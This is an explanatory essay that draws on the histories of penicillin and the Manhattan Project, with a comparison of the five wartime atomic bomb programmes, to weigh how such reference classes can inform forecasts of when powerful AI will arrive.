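# How dangerous technologies were developed, and what their histories suggest about AI timelines

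## What does it mean to trace how a dangerous technology came about?

A dangerous technology is one that can harm people on a mass scale, whether or not its makers intend the harm. Nuclear, chemical and biological weapons are the usual examples, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) names all three as hazardous technologies that pose significant global risks. Long-range missiles also count because they can carry such weapons to another continent. An accident could also cause mass harm. The physicists who developed the first atomic bombs had to work out whether an explosion might ignite the atmosphere, which Ord (2022) treats as a separate case in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*.

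Some researchers now count artificial intelligence (AI) among dangerous technologies, although it is a general-purpose technology and not a weapon. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) likens its destructive potential to that of nuclear weapons. The worry is mostly about powerful AI, meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people.

An AI timeline is a forecast of when a stated level of AI will exist. It is usually a probability distribution, with perhaps a 10 per cent chance by one year and an even chance by a later one. The dates depend heavily on the level stated. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted under human direction, cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers. The median date was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every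 task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

Nobody can yet score forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive, because none has come due. Ord, in *Broad Timelines*, thinks there is not enough evidence to pin down the date. Powerful AI also has no precedent, so forecasters look to the histories of other technologies. They pick a reference class, a set of past cases similar enough to supply a base rate, meaning how often such efforts succeed or how many years they take. Ord recommends the atomic bomb as one such case, though only as "a detailed account of another traveller's journey in a nearby land", and he warns against fitting one's expectations too closely to it.

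Drawing lessons about AI from nuclear history is contentious. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that do so and found the same differences coming up repeatedly: AI is software, private companies lead it, and it has uses throughout the economy. She argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts, cautionary tales and a wider sense of what policies are possible, none of which requires a close likeness. That seems right for policy, but it helps forecasters less, because an estimate in years does depend on how alike the technologies are. *AI is (not) the new* (2026), a workshop paper about AI's effects on culture, argues that broad historical analogies convey how big a change is without isolating the properties that the comparison depends on, and this problem applies here too. For timing, the relevant comparison is between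 pathways, the sequences of discoveries, decisions, investments and engineering work that lead from an idea to a working technology.

### Four dates

How long a technology took to develop depends on which events mark the start and the end. Popular accounts often mix up four dates. The idea is when someone sees a principle on which the technology could work. The proof is when someone demonstrates that it does work, even if only weakly. The major commitment is when a government or company gives the project top priority and a budget to match. The first usable version is when the technology does its intended job in practice.

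Penicillin shows how far apart these can be. It is a medicine, not a weapon, but its dates are well documented, and wartime governments pushed its development in the same years as the bomb's. The usual story starts on 3 September 1928, when Alexander Fleming, a bacteriologist in London, returned from holiday and noticed that a mould on one of his dishes had cleared the bacteria around it. According to the American Chemical Society's *Discovery and Development of Penicillin*, his assistants could not purify the active substance, and his 1929 paper mentioned its possible use in treatment only in passing. Gaynes (2017), in *The Discovery of Penicillin*, writes that a decade then passed without progress in isolating a drug.

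Howard Florey and Ernst Chain took up the problem at Oxford in 1939. Their team infected eight mice with a lethal strain of bacteria and gave penicillin to four of them. By the next morning the four untreated mice were dead and the others were alive. Norman Heatley, who stayed up to watch, wrote in his journal, "It really looks as if penicillin may be of practical importance" (quoted in National WWII Museum, 2017). Sources disagree even on the year of the experiment. Gaynes dates it to 25 May 1939, while the American Chemical Society gives 1940, which fits better with the paper's publication in August 1940.

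The first patient to receive Oxford's penicillin, a policeman, was injected on 12 February 1941. He improved within days but died when the supply ran out. Florey went to the United States that summer to look for manufacturers, and in December the head of the drug company Merck told a meeting that industry would make the kilogram Florey needed if some promising yields held up. One could date the commitment to that meeting, but top priority for building materials came only in 1943, when the War Production Board, the agency running American war industry, took charge of production and selected 21 companies after investigating more than 175. A chronology in The Spokesman-Review, a regional American newspaper, dates the Board's plan for mass distribution to July of that year. Pfizer opened the first commercial plant for large-scale production in deep tanks on 1 March 1944, and the drug was available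 in ordinary American pharmacies from 15 March 1945.

The starting point can also be set earlier. *Why Do Antibiotics Exist?* begins in the 1890s with the German scientist Paul Ehrlich, who had the idea of pairing a dye-like compound that enters a cell with a toxin that kills it. The date of proof can be set earlier too. Henry (2019), in *Etymologia*, records that Cecil Paine, a pathologist in Sheffield, successfully treated newborns' eye infections with penicillin in 1930, ten years before the mouse experiments. Hardly anybody followed it up. Paine had no supply of the drug, so his was a first use but not a first usable version.

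The table gives the interval from each plausible start to each plausible finish, taking the mouse experiment as 25 May 1940.

| Clock starts | First Oxford patient, February 1941 | First large deep-tank plant, March 1944 | American pharmacies, March 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ehrlich's idea, 1890s | over 41 years | over 44 years | over 45 years |
| Fleming's dish, September 1928 | 12 years 5 months | 15 years 6 months | 16 years 6 months |
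| Oxford mouse experiment, May 1940 | 9 months | 3 years 9 months | 4 years 10 months |
| War Production Board's plan, July 1943 | already past | 8 months | 1 year 8 months |

Penicillin therefore took anywhere from eight months to four and a half decades, depending on the starting date. Similarly, the atomic bomb took six and a half years from the discovery of fission, but nearly twelve from the first idea of a nuclear chain reaction. Before applying any such figure to AI, a forecaster has to decide which of the four dates AI has already passed. A forecaster who thinks the key idea is still missing should use the top rows of the table, while one who thinks only scale and engineering remain should use the bottom row.

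### Ideas, prerequisites and labour

A breakthrough is a single discovery or idea that removes the main obstacle to a technology. By that definition, Fleming's observation is a doubtful case. It started the development of penicillin, but the main obstacle for the next decade was purifying the unstable compound, and after 1940 the main obstacle was producing enough of it.

Prerequisites are the steps that people must complete before the technology can work. Some are necessary on every route. Penicillin, for example, required a mould that produced it and a way of extracting the drug. Others are necessary only on one of several routes. Manufacturers could grow the mould on the surface of a liquid in bottles or submerged in large aerated tanks, and some worried that chemists would learn to synthesise the drug and make the tanks worthless. Ord diagrams the bomb's prerequisites as steps joined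 by "and" and "or". The distinction matters for forecasting because a failure at an "and" step stops everything, while a failure at an "or" step may only cause a delay.

Ord also divides the work into insight and grind. Insight is sudden progress by very talented individuals, such as a theoretical discovery. Grind is steady progress that comes from large amounts of money or less skilled labour. He says there is a continuum between the two, and penicillin has examples from the middle of it. A government laboratory in Peoria, Illinois, found that corn-steep liquor, a by-product of processing maize, raised the yield tenfold. This was less of a sudden insight than it looks, because the laboratory had been trying to find a use for the liquor and put it into nearly all its fermentation work. The search for a better mould was closer to pure grind. People sent in soil samples from around the world,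 and the most productive strain turned up on a mouldy cantaloupe from a Peoria fruit market. American penicillin output then rose about eightyfold in a year, from 21 billion units in 1943 to 1,663 billion in 1944.

Budgets are a poor guide to the balance between the two. Ord points out that scientists were cheap to hire but very hard to find, so spending figures understate how difficult the insights were.

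### The dispute

The central question is whether dangerous technologies depend on rare ideas or on accumulated, deliberate work. If they depend on rare ideas, powerful AI might be decades away or might arrive soon after somebody has the right one, and extra money would do little to affect when it arrives. If they depend on accumulated work, the timing is mostly determined by spending, labour and political will, and outsiders could get some warning by watching the effort grow.

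A lack of ideas or a lack of effort could explain penicillin's lost decade. Fleming's assistants and the biochemist Harold Raistrick tried to purify the substance and failed, and a newly discovered laboratory technique helped the Oxford team, which suggests that the project needed new ideas. But Korzekwa (2022), in *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, blames the delay largely on scepticism and misunderstanding about the drug. Gaynes adds that interest in such medicines had faded by the early 1930s and returned only after a different group of compounds, the sulfa drugs, succeeded. Once a determined team took on the problem, it had enough penicillin for the mouse experiment in about a year, growing the mould in baths, bedpans and milk churns. One case is weak evidence, but this one seems to favour effort over ideas, at least for the years after 1928.

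It also weakens the link between rare ideas and short warning. Fleming's idea was in print for more than a decade before anybody could use it at scale. Korzekwa, who looked at technologies including flight, the telegraph and the laser, thinks this is fairly typical. He finds that first versions are nearly always poor and that rapid improvement follows. A poor first version can serve as a warning if people recognise it as one. He names the first nuclear weapon as the clearest exception, since its builders needed something usable in war straight away and solved many of the practical problems before they tested anything. He puts the chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong at roughly 50 per cent.

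### What the histories miss

Failed projects mostly leave no trace, so any reference class of past technologies is subject to survivorship bias. Ehrlich's drug for syphilis reached patients in 1910, and by Gaynes's account exhaustive searches for similar drugs then produced nothing else against bacterial infections for twenty years. A list of finished medicines would omit those searches. A class that contains only finished technologies has a success rate of 100 per cent by construction. Its average development time is probably also too short, because the slowest projects are still going or have been abandoned. Korzekwa acknowledges a related problem in his own sample. Most of his cases started as crowdsourced suggestions of sudden leaps in performance, and the selection favoured technologies with clear measures of progress.

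Fame also distorts accounts of success. According to a University of Oxford history of penicillin, Fleming's part became common knowledge over the decades, while the contributions of Florey, Chain, Heatley and Andrew Moyer, who worked on yields at Peoria, faded from public memory. These four made Fleming's idea work, so anyone who learns the history of technology from famous names will tend to overrate insight.

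Secrecy also hides some successes. During the German occupation of the Netherlands, a yeast company in Delft made penicillin under the code name Bacinol. Its scientists started with only Fleming's 1929 paper, grew their mould in milk bottles, and gave the German guard gin so that he slept through the afternoons. Gaynes, writing in 2017, notes that information about wartime work of this kind had become available only in the previous 10 to 15 years. The Delft work suggests that the vast effort by two Allied governments was needed to supply penicillin in bulk but not to make it, whereas the history known until then suggested it was needed for both. However, the company's work was not fully independent of the Allied effort, because a Swiss journal article with details of the Allied results reached it in the summer of 1944 and helped its scientists isolate the drug.

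The official history of the atomic bomb was deliberately selective. The US government released the Smyth Report, its public account of the project, on 12 August 1945, three days after the bombing of Nagasaki. According to Ord, the report covered uranium separation, the reactors and plutonium production. It did not mention implosion, the method behind the plutonium bomb and one of the project's hardest scientific problems. Because its first readers learned much about the enormous plants and nothing about implosion, they would have overestimated how much the project depended on laborious industrial work rather than on solving scientific problems.

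## What steps did the atomic bomb take, and which took the most time and money?

The United States built two kinds of atomic bomb during the Second World War, one from uranium and one from plutonium. They needed different factories and designs but relied on the same physics.

The number of protons in an atom's nucleus determines which element the atom is. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and physicists call these variants isotopes. Natural uranium is more than 99 per cent uranium-238 and 0.7 per cent uranium-235, which has three fewer neutrons.

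When a neutron hits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus can split into two lighter ones, which is called fission. *The Manhattan Project* (Gosling 2010), an official history for the US Department of Energy, explains that the pieces weigh slightly less than the original nucleus, and the missing mass turns into energy. A single fission releases too little energy to be useful, by a factor that Ord puts at more than 10^20 (one followed by 20 zeros). But each fission also releases new neutrons, usually two, which can split further nuclei. If more than one of them does so on average, the number of fissions grows at every step. This is a chain reaction, which a reactor keeps under control and a bomb lets run. If the number of fissions doubles at each step, it grows by a factor of 10^20 in about 67 steps.

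Uranium-238 cannot sustain an explosive chain reaction, so a uranium bomb needs concentrated uranium-235. The two isotopes are chemically identical, and separating them depends on a tiny difference in weight. A plutonium bomb avoids this separation. Inside a reactor, some of the uranium-238 absorbs neutrons and eventually becomes plutonium, which fissions much as uranium-235 does. Because plutonium is a different element, chemists can extract it from the uranium, which is far easier than separating isotopes.

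### The prerequisites

Ord's diagram of prerequisites starts with three necessary parts: the basic concepts, major political commitment, and the development of a bomb. A country needed both basic concepts, fission and the chain reaction, but developing either kind of bomb was enough. The table shows what each kind required.

| Bomb | Every one of these | Any one of these |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium | The idea of a bomb using fast neutrons; natural uranium; separated uranium-235; a "gun-type" design | Separation by centrifuge, electromagnetism, gaseous diffusion or thermal diffusion |
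| Plutonium | The idea of a plutonium bomb; natural uranium; an efficient reactor layout; a working reactor; chemical extraction; an implosion design | A reactor using graphite or one using heavy water, both of which slow neutrons down |

Ord's diagram shows six routes, one for each of four separation methods and two types of reactor. Only five were complete, because thermal diffusion could not enrich uranium far enough by itself, and Ord includes it only for completeness. Every route needed natural uranium, so in practice it was as indispensable as fission, even though it appears in the lower branches of the diagram.

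He also divides the work on each separation method into finding a technique that worked, which took some insight, and building and running it on an industrial scale, which took laborious work by a great many people.

Ord grades each step as easy, medium, hard or extreme. Almost every major power could complete an easy step in less than a year. Some powers failed at a medium step or lost years on it. A hard step took the best people in the world about a year of concerted effort. An extreme step took either many years of worldwide scientific inquiry or the largest industrial project ever undertaken. He based the grades on how long each step took, how many national programmes failed at it, and the details of the case.

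By his account, the steps varied widely in difficulty. Physicists began causing fission in the laboratory in 1934, but for four years they mistook the results for new heavy elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested the right explanation in 1934, but she offered no proof and had little influence. The chain reaction was easy to think of once fission was known. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist, had already had the idea in 1933, and after the news of fission came out in January 1939, Enrico Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each thought of it independently within about a week. The gun-type design was also fairly easy, but isotope separation required an enormous industry and implosion required exceptional scientists.

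The diagram can't be used to estimate dates, because it gives no durations and does not fix the order of the steps. For example, every country that tried to build a bomb began designing reactors before it had the idea of using plutonium. The diagram also omits some useful connections. Reactors helped physicists understand uranium well enough to build the uranium bomb, although a uranium bomb does not strictly require a reactor. The grades rest on only five wartime programmes, so one team's bad measurement could make a step look harder than it was.

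### From Berlin to Hiroshima

In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons and found barium, a much lighter element. Lise Meitner and Otto Frisch worked out the basic theory of nuclear fission within weeks, and Niels Bohr brought the news to New York on 16 January 1939.

American officials were slow to take an interest. According to the Smyth Report, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the first approach came in March 1939, when George Pegram of Columbia University telephoned the Navy Department. The Navy met Fermi and asked to be kept informed. Szilard and another Hungarian physicist, Eugene Wigner, then turned to Albert Einstein, who wrote to President Roosevelt in August. The letter warned that "extremely powerful bombs" were conceivable and that Germany was probably working on them. Alexander Sachs, an economist who advised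 the president informally, could not present it until 11 October. By Gosling's account, Roosevelt worried at first about finding the money, but was persuaded over breakfast the next day and set up a committee to study uranium. Lyman Briggs, director of the National Bureau of Standards, chaired it.

This committee oversaw the work for most of the next three years. Ord describes it as badly run and short of resources, but scientists still made important progress. In March 1940 physicists at Columbia and the University of Minnesota proved that uranium-235 was the isotope that slow neutrons split. A team at Berkeley discovered neptunium, the element between uranium and plutonium, in 1940, and isolated plutonium in early 1941. Fermi and Szilard had already realised in July 1939 that a uniform mixture of uranium and graphite made a poor reactor, and Szilard soon found a much better layout. Smyth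 adds that physicists lacked the data to calculate the best dimensions, so they had to measure how uranium absorbed neutrons in the laboratory before the layout was useful.

Historians disagree about whether the Americans were missing a crucial idea at this stage. A bomb that relied on slow neutrons would blow itself apart before much of the uranium had reacted. Ord writes that the American programme overlooked this for two years, until the British pointed out the problem and suggested using fast neutrons instead. Gosling writes that physicists already knew by 1940 that a bomb would need fast neutrons, but didn't know whether uranium-235 could sustain a chain reaction with them, because nobody had the small amount of enriched material needed to test it. In either case, British calculations moved the question forward before anybody had samples.

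A British committee code-named MAUD reported in July 1941 that there was a reasonable chance of producing a bomb before the war ended. This summary of its conclusion comes from a British government statement in the press files of the Manhattan District, the US Army organisation that later built the bomb. Britain sent a copy of the report to Briggs, who filed it without showing it to his scientists. Mark Oliphant, an Australian physicist in the British programme, flew to the United States to find out why nobody had replied. He told Ernest Lawrence, who ran the radiation laboratory at Berkeley, about the British results, and both men pressed for action in Washington.

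The commitment then came in stages. Ord dates it to September 1942, but attitudes had changed by the end of 1941, once the United States was at war. Smyth records that on 18 December 1941 James Conant, one of the government's chief scientific advisers, announced an "all-out effort" to the S-1 Section, as the reorganised uranium committee was now known. According to the Nuclear Museum, the section gave Lawrence $400,000 that day for his work on electromagnetic separation. His plant eventually cost over a thousand times as much. Ord's later date seems right, because in December 1941 the project still lacked top priority and a large budget. The museum's account of the committee says that Conant and his superior, Vannevar Bush, realised S-1 lacked the resources for full-scale construction and turned to the Army.

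In September 1942 the Army put Leslie Groves in charge of the project, which received a high priority rating, AA-1. Groves was a general known for getting things built. According to the Department of Energy, civilian scientists handed the project over to the Army from December 1942 to May 1943. Oppenheimer led the design laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The project separated uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and produced plutonium at Hanford in Washington State.

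When Groves took over, nobody had yet achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. In November 1942 workers were still assembling the experimental reactor under the stands of the University of Chicago's football stadium. The government made its major commitment before anyone had shown that a chain reaction would work, because of calculations and fear of Germany. Penicillin's large factories, by contrast, came years after the mouse experiment.

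The designers had to change the plutonium bomb during the project because reactor-made plutonium contained an impurity that would set off the chain reaction too early in a gun-type bomb. They switched to implosion, a much faster way of bringing the material together, which they had luckily already considered. They tested a plutonium device in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945. The uranium bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, and a plutonium bomb hit Nagasaki three days later.

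| Phase | Dates | Length | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| No government commitment | December 1938 to October 1939 | 10 months | Negligible |
| Minor commitment | October 1939 to September 1942 | 2 years 11 months | About $15 million |
| Major commitment | September 1942 to August 1945 | 2 years 11 months | About $1.8 billion |

Ord rounds these to half a year, three years and three years, or 6.5 years in all. The actual total is slightly longer. When Groves arrived, about 56 per cent of the time had passed, but less than 1 per cent of the money had been spent.

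### Money and labour

Ord puts total American spending up to the end of August 1945 at $1.83 billion, or about $30 billion in 2016 prices. Of this, $1.755 billion is the sum of the entries for August 1942 to August 1945 in a monthly table from *The New World* (1962), the official history by Richard Hewlett and Oscar Anderson. A reader reproduced the table in the comments under *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein 2013), an article by a historian of nuclear secrecy. Ord adds $76 million for adapting bombers and training their crews.

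That addition looks like a mistake. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* gives the same $76 million, but under a heading that labels all figures as 1996 dollars. Converted at the rate implied by its cost table, this is less than $7 million in wartime dollars. The total would then be about $1.76 billion, some 4 per cent lower than Ord's, which doesn't affect his argument.

The $15 million figure for the years before Groves is less certain. Hewlett and Anderson's table starts in August 1942 and lists the $15 million as a transfer that month to the Office of Scientific Research and Development, the civilian agency above S-1. It may not include everything the government had spent since 1939. But even if the true figure were twice as high, spending after September 1942 would be about 60 times as large as spending before then.

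The spending also came late. The Army recorded only $1.1 million in spending from September to December 1942. Monthly spending first passed $10 million in May 1943 and peaked at $111 million in August 1944. Part of the lag is due to bookkeeping, because civilian contracts were still running until the handover was complete. Still, even someone with access to the accounts would have struggled to see the scale of the commitment until several months after Groves took over.

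*The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013) breaks down the costs by site up to the end of 1945. The right-hand column of the table below shows Ord's percentages, which are slightly lower because his total includes the cost of the bombers.

| Site or activity | Wartime dollars | Share without bombers | Share with bombers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge, all plants | $1,188 million | 63% | 60% |
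| of which gaseous diffusion | $512 million | 27% | 26% |
| of which electromagnetic separation | $478 million | 25% | 24% |
| Hanford | $390 million | 21% | 20% |
| Special materials, mostly uranium | $103 million | 5% | 5% |
| Los Alamos | $74 million | 4% | 4% |
| Other research and development | $70 million | 4% | 4% |
| Overheads and heavy water | $64 million | 3% | 3% |

Construction took 73 per cent of the project's total cost, and 89 per cent at the gaseous diffusion plant, so the Americans were paying for a system that could keep producing bombs. Brookings calculates an average cost of $5 billion in 1996 dollars for each of the four devices the project had made, but this average is a poor guide to the cost of one more bomb. According to Ord, another plutonium bomb would have been ready ten days after Nagasaki, and another ten days after that.

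The project was big relative to the economy, but affordable. Ord puts its peak share of gross domestic product (GDP) at a two-thousandth in one place and at 0.4 per cent, eight times as much, in another. The monthly accounts support the higher figure. Spending in 1944 was $939 million. Ord's estimate that the whole project cost 0.75 per cent of a year's GDP implies a GDP of about $244 billion, so the 1944 spending was about 0.4 per cent of it. The whole project cost less than 1 per cent of American war spending, and the country spent about three times as much on tanks. Some popular claims exaggerate the scale. One of Wellerstein's readers quoted a claim that Oak Ridge used a seventh of the country's electricity, and Wellerstein replied that the physicist Cameron Reed had found the actual records, which showed about 0.9 per cent.

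The number of workers peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, less than two years after Groves took charge. This figure covers contractors but not several thousand military personnel. Far more people worked on the project in total, because turnover was high. Among construction workers, it averaged 20 per cent a month at Hanford and 17 per cent at Oak Ridge. Common reasons for resigning were illness, bad conditions and other jobs. Wellerstein used these rates to estimate that about 485,000 people had worked on the bomb by August 1945. He treats each hire as a different person, so anyone who left and came back counts twice. Ord estimates the total labour at 220,000 person-years, which, spread across 485,000 people, would mean an average stay of little more than five months.

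The spending figures agree largely because Ord, Wellerstein and Brookings all rely on the same two pages of Hewlett and Anderson. *The President and the Bomb*, a website on the history of nuclear weapons, notes that Hewlett had access to classified files but that government officials could alter his text, and it recommends treating the book as a "first draft". In *Interview with Dr. James Conant* (Groueff 1965), Conant said he did not know how Hewlett and Anderson could have learned of a reaction they attributed to him. That is a reason for caution about the motives the book describes, but it hardly affects the spending figures.

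### What set the date

More money in 1939 would not have produced a bomb by 1942, because some of the ideas were still missing. Nobody had proved which isotope slow neutrons split until March 1940, and the American idea of a plutonium bomb dates from May 1940. By July 1941, though, Britain's MAUD report had set out the case for a uranium bomb, and the Berkeley team had isolated plutonium. From then on, the delay was mostly due to indecision. Groves was appointed 14 months after the MAUD report, and 14 months is a reasonable estimate of the time a more alert government could have saved. A better-run American committee might have saved more by reaching the British conclusions itself.

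After September 1942 the two bombs had different bottlenecks. For the uranium bomb, the bottleneck was enriched uranium. A review committee under the physicist Arthur Compton had concluded in its 1941 *Report of the Uranium Committee* that a chain reaction should be easy to produce with enough uranium-235. The design was simple enough for the Americans to drop the bomb on Hiroshima without a full test. Its date depended on how fast Oak Ridge could enrich uranium, which in turn depended on construction, labour and access to scarce supplies. The Manhattan District (1947) acknowledged in an official history that the pace of its work depended to a great extent on the priority ratings used to allocate those supplies. Money alone was not enough, because other war projects were competing for the same goods.

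The plutonium bomb depended more on scientific talent. Hanford produced its plutonium for about a third of what Oak Ridge cost, but implosion was exceptionally difficult. Ord thinks it probably would not have been ready in time without the mathematician John von Neumann, the physicist Edward Teller and the chemist George Kistiakowsky.

All the scientific work, at Los Alamos and elsewhere, made up only 8 per cent of the project's cost. That share doesn't measure how long the project would have been delayed without the scientists. They were cheap but scarce, and radar research needed some of the same people. The Atomic Heritage Foundation estimated for Ord that 6,000 to 10,000 scientists took part. American universities supplied some of them, and others were Jewish scientists whom Hitler had driven out of Europe. Extra money could buy more concrete, pumps and construction workers, but it could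 not have trained many more of the best scientists within six years.

Wellerstein thinks people instead give the scientists too much attention. Los Alamos dominates popular histories, even though about 80 per cent of the money went on producing uranium-235 and plutonium. He quotes Oppenheimer, who told Congress in 1945 that the bomb could not have been built without scientists, or by scientists alone. Wellerstein also argues that the Smyth Report concentrated on physics because physicists around the world already knew most of it, and that it left out the chemistry, metallurgy and engineering know-how. If so, its first readers would have underrated the industrial work as well as the science of implosion. Both distortions seem real. The report gave the general principles but left out much of the scientific and industrial knowledge needed to put them into practice.

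Oppenheimer's remark fits the evidence better than a purely scientific or purely industrial account. Oak Ridge took 60 per cent of the money, but the longest delay came from a committee that spent very little. Forecasters therefore can't assume that the most expensive part of a project determines when it will be finished.

### Why the Americans tried every route

By the spring of 1942 four methods of making bomb material looked promising: gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation, the centrifuge and the production of plutonium. Hershberg's *Conant & the Bomb* describes how Conant met the heads of the research programmes on 23 May and found that they disagreed about which was best. He could recommend an expensive programme to pursue them all, which he called "Napoleonic", or choose one method and risk ending up with no bomb.

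Conant reasoned that if several methods were likely to work, the Germans would probably get a bomb too. He thought they might be as much as a year ahead and wrote that "Three months' delay might be fatal." If the military had considered atomic bombs only a useful addition to its weapons, he would have seen much less need to pursue all four methods. He also worried that disappointed scientists would complain publicly if he cancelled their projects. He recommended continuing with all four, and Roosevelt approved on 17 June after asking whether the money was available.

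The extra money raised the chance that at least one method would work in time. Suppose that each of four methods had an even chance of working by a given date, independently of the others. The probability that at least one would succeed by then is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94 per cent. Trying them one after another could eventually give the same chance of success, but each failure would add months or years. A project that tries them all at once has to wait only for the first to succeed. The real benefit was smaller than in this example because the methods were not independent. They all needed uranium, and they competed for labour and supplies. Trying several methods also does nothing to speed up steps that all of them require, such as political decisions.

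Conant's doubts show why it was worth pursuing all four methods. He was especially sceptical about plutonium, which nobody had yet produced in visible quantities. If he had been forced to cut one method in the summer of 1942, he might well have chosen plutonium, which turned out to be the cheapest and produced the most bombs. Ord suggests that the Americans might also have abandoned plutonium if they had known from the start that it would require implosion.

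He finds it remarkable that two such different branches finished within three days of each other, and he credits accurate timetabling and a willingness to spend more on whichever was falling behind. But three days is the interval between the bombings, and the plutonium test took place three weeks before Hiroshima. A project that pursued only plutonium would have had its first atomic explosion at least as early and for much less money. The uranium programme protected against a failure of implosion, and nobody could have known in 1942 that this protection would be unnecessary.

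Working on several separation methods also had an unplanned benefit. Late in the war, engineers realised that the methods, which had begun as alternatives, were most efficient at different stages of enrichment, and linked them in series. Thermal diffusion, which was useless on its own, became a good first stage.

The Americans dropped the centrifuge in the autumn of 1942, when Conant called it the "weakest horse". After the war, small teams in the United States and the Soviet Union made it work with fairly minor changes based on existing engineering, and it proved about 50 times as efficient as the other methods. Ord thinks the wartime teams settled too quickly on a basic design and then only adjusted the details. If one of them had started over, the Americans might have avoided much of the enormous industrial effort and expense at Oak Ridge.

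## Why did five wartime bomb programmes that began from the same discovery end so differently?

The United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all had official programmes studying uranium fission during the Second World War, but only the United States had a bomb when the war ended. Ord calls this "something of a natural experiment", a case in which events rather than researchers varied the conditions. Comparing the five programmes helps separate the steps that were hard for everyone from those that only one team failed at.

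The first of the experiment's two weaknesses is that the programmes were not independent. Britain shared its results with the Americans and later joined their project, and Soviet spies stole from both, so only Germany and Japan worked largely on their own. Open publications also linked the teams. In the Nuclear Museum's *David Holloway's Interview* (2018), Holloway, a historian of the Soviet bomb, describes a 1940 paper by Rudolf Peierls, a refugee physicist in Birmingham, on how much material an explosive chain reaction would need. Peierls and Otto Frisch built on it that year in a secret memorandum arguing that a bomb would need kilograms of uranium-235, not tons. The British government set up the MAUD committee in response. Two Soviet physicists, Yakov Zeldovich and Yulii Khariton, used the same published paper to reach a similar conclusion in 1941.

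The other weakness is that the countries differed in too many ways, as the table shows. With five cases and one success, the outcomes alone are not enough to identify which difference mattered most. The order of events inside each programme is better evidence.

| Country | Wartime commitment | People | Exposure to the war | Position in August 1945 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Minor from 1939, major from September 1942 | 125,000 at the peak | Factories out of reach of the enemy | Two working kinds of bomb |
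| Britain | Moderate from 1940, then pooled with the American project | Six physicists on the original MAUD committee | Air raids | Partner in the American project |
| Germany | Moderate from 1939, cut back from December 1941 | About 1,000 | Heavy bombing, then occupation | No chain reaction |
| Soviet Union | Small from 1939, halted in June 1941, restarted in September 1942 | Probably 1,000 or fewer in early 1945 | Invasion and vast destruction | No chain reaction, but detailed American secrets |
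| Japan | Moderate from 1941 | About 100 researchers | Heavy bombing | No bomb |

### Opposite decisions in the same month

Germany started faster than the United States. Its Army took over uranium research within weeks of the outbreak of war, and *Mythos Atombombe* puts the programme's funding at about 1 million Reichsmarks a year, spread over 22 institutes in 12 cities. American spending was also modest at first. *Piles of piles* (Reed, 2020), a comparison of early reactor work in six countries, reports that the US government awarded contracts worth only about $300,000 between autumn 1940 and the attack on Pearl Harbor.

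The German and American programmes diverged in December 1941. On 5 December Erich Schumann, who oversaw the work for the German Army, told the institutes that it could continue only if they were certain of an application in the foreseeable future. On 16 December the Army decided to cut its funding sharply and return the project to a civilian research council. Two days later the American uranium committee heard that its work was now an all-out effort.

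An American scientific review had estimated in November that bombs might be available in three or four years if the country spared no effort, and the German physicists also expected a bomb to take years. Holloway points out that the British and Americans did not expect the war with Germany to end in the next two or three years. The German Army, stuck outside Moscow with a strained economy behind it, needed weapons sooner. Each government's estimate of how long it had left to fight therefore mattered as much as its estimate of how long the bomb would take.

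The Soviet leadership had even less reason to wait for a weapon that was years away. A copy of the MAUD report reached Moscow in the autumn of 1941, while German troops were advancing on the city, and nobody acted on it. Stalin signed a directive to investigate a uranium bomb on 28 September 1942, the same month Groves took over the American project. But by Ord's count, the programme had only about 20 scientists and 30 support staff in 1943.

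Access to materials helps explain these differences. The Soviet Union and Japan were short of uranium. Germany had uranium but got its heavy water from a plant in Norway that Allied bombers and saboteurs repeatedly attacked. A lack of good physicists does not explain the differences, since Germany had Hahn, who discovered fission, and Werner Heisenberg, one of the founders of quantum mechanics, and Soviet physics was strong before the war.

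### Three errors that closed a route

Germany needed heavy water because it had rejected graphite as a moderator, the material that slows neutrons in a reactor. In January 1941 the Heidelberg physicist Walther Bothe concluded from an experiment that graphite absorbed too many neutrons. The British made a similar mistake, and Reed notes that a French test in late 1939 also failed to show that graphite was suitable.

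Ord suggests that impure samples may have caused the false readings. He also writes that the Germans never discovered their error, but Physics Today (1990) contradicts this. Wilhelm Hanle, another physicist in the German programme, showed that even very pure graphite from Siemens contained boron and cadmium, which absorb neutrons strongly. Bothe had missed these impurities because they escaped into the air when he burned the graphite to ash.

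More recent research questions whether the mistake mattered. *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II* (2024) disputes the usual story, in which boron and air gaps between the bricks misled Bothe. The journal EPJ's summary of this research reports that the Americans were also using incorrect values for carbon in 1942, but had much purer graphite. Their manufacturers could make it from petroleum coke, whereas German graphite came from coal and contained more boron. On this account, it was sensible for Germany to give up graphite because it had none that was good enough.

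How long the error delayed Germany depends on which account is right. The Americans achieved a chain reaction in December 1942, and the Germans still had not done so when Allied troops captured their last reactor in April 1945, so the error had delayed them by at most about two years and five months by then. It caused much less of the delay if German industry could not have purified graphite anyway, though Hanle's finding suggests that somebody could have asked industry to try. Britain lost little time because the Americans told it about the mistake and the two countries were soon working together.

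Soviet physicists measured graphite correctly and published the result in 1940, but they considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator. They calculated that such a reactor would need enriched uranium, which seemed to put reactors out of reach. In March 1943 spies reported that the British and Americans were working on reactors with natural uranium. The physicists then considered other arrangements and almost immediately found the lattice, in which lumps of uranium sit at regular intervals inside the moderator. The error lasted nearly three years, but the German invasion had stopped most of the work for more than half that time, so they probably lost closer to one year of research.

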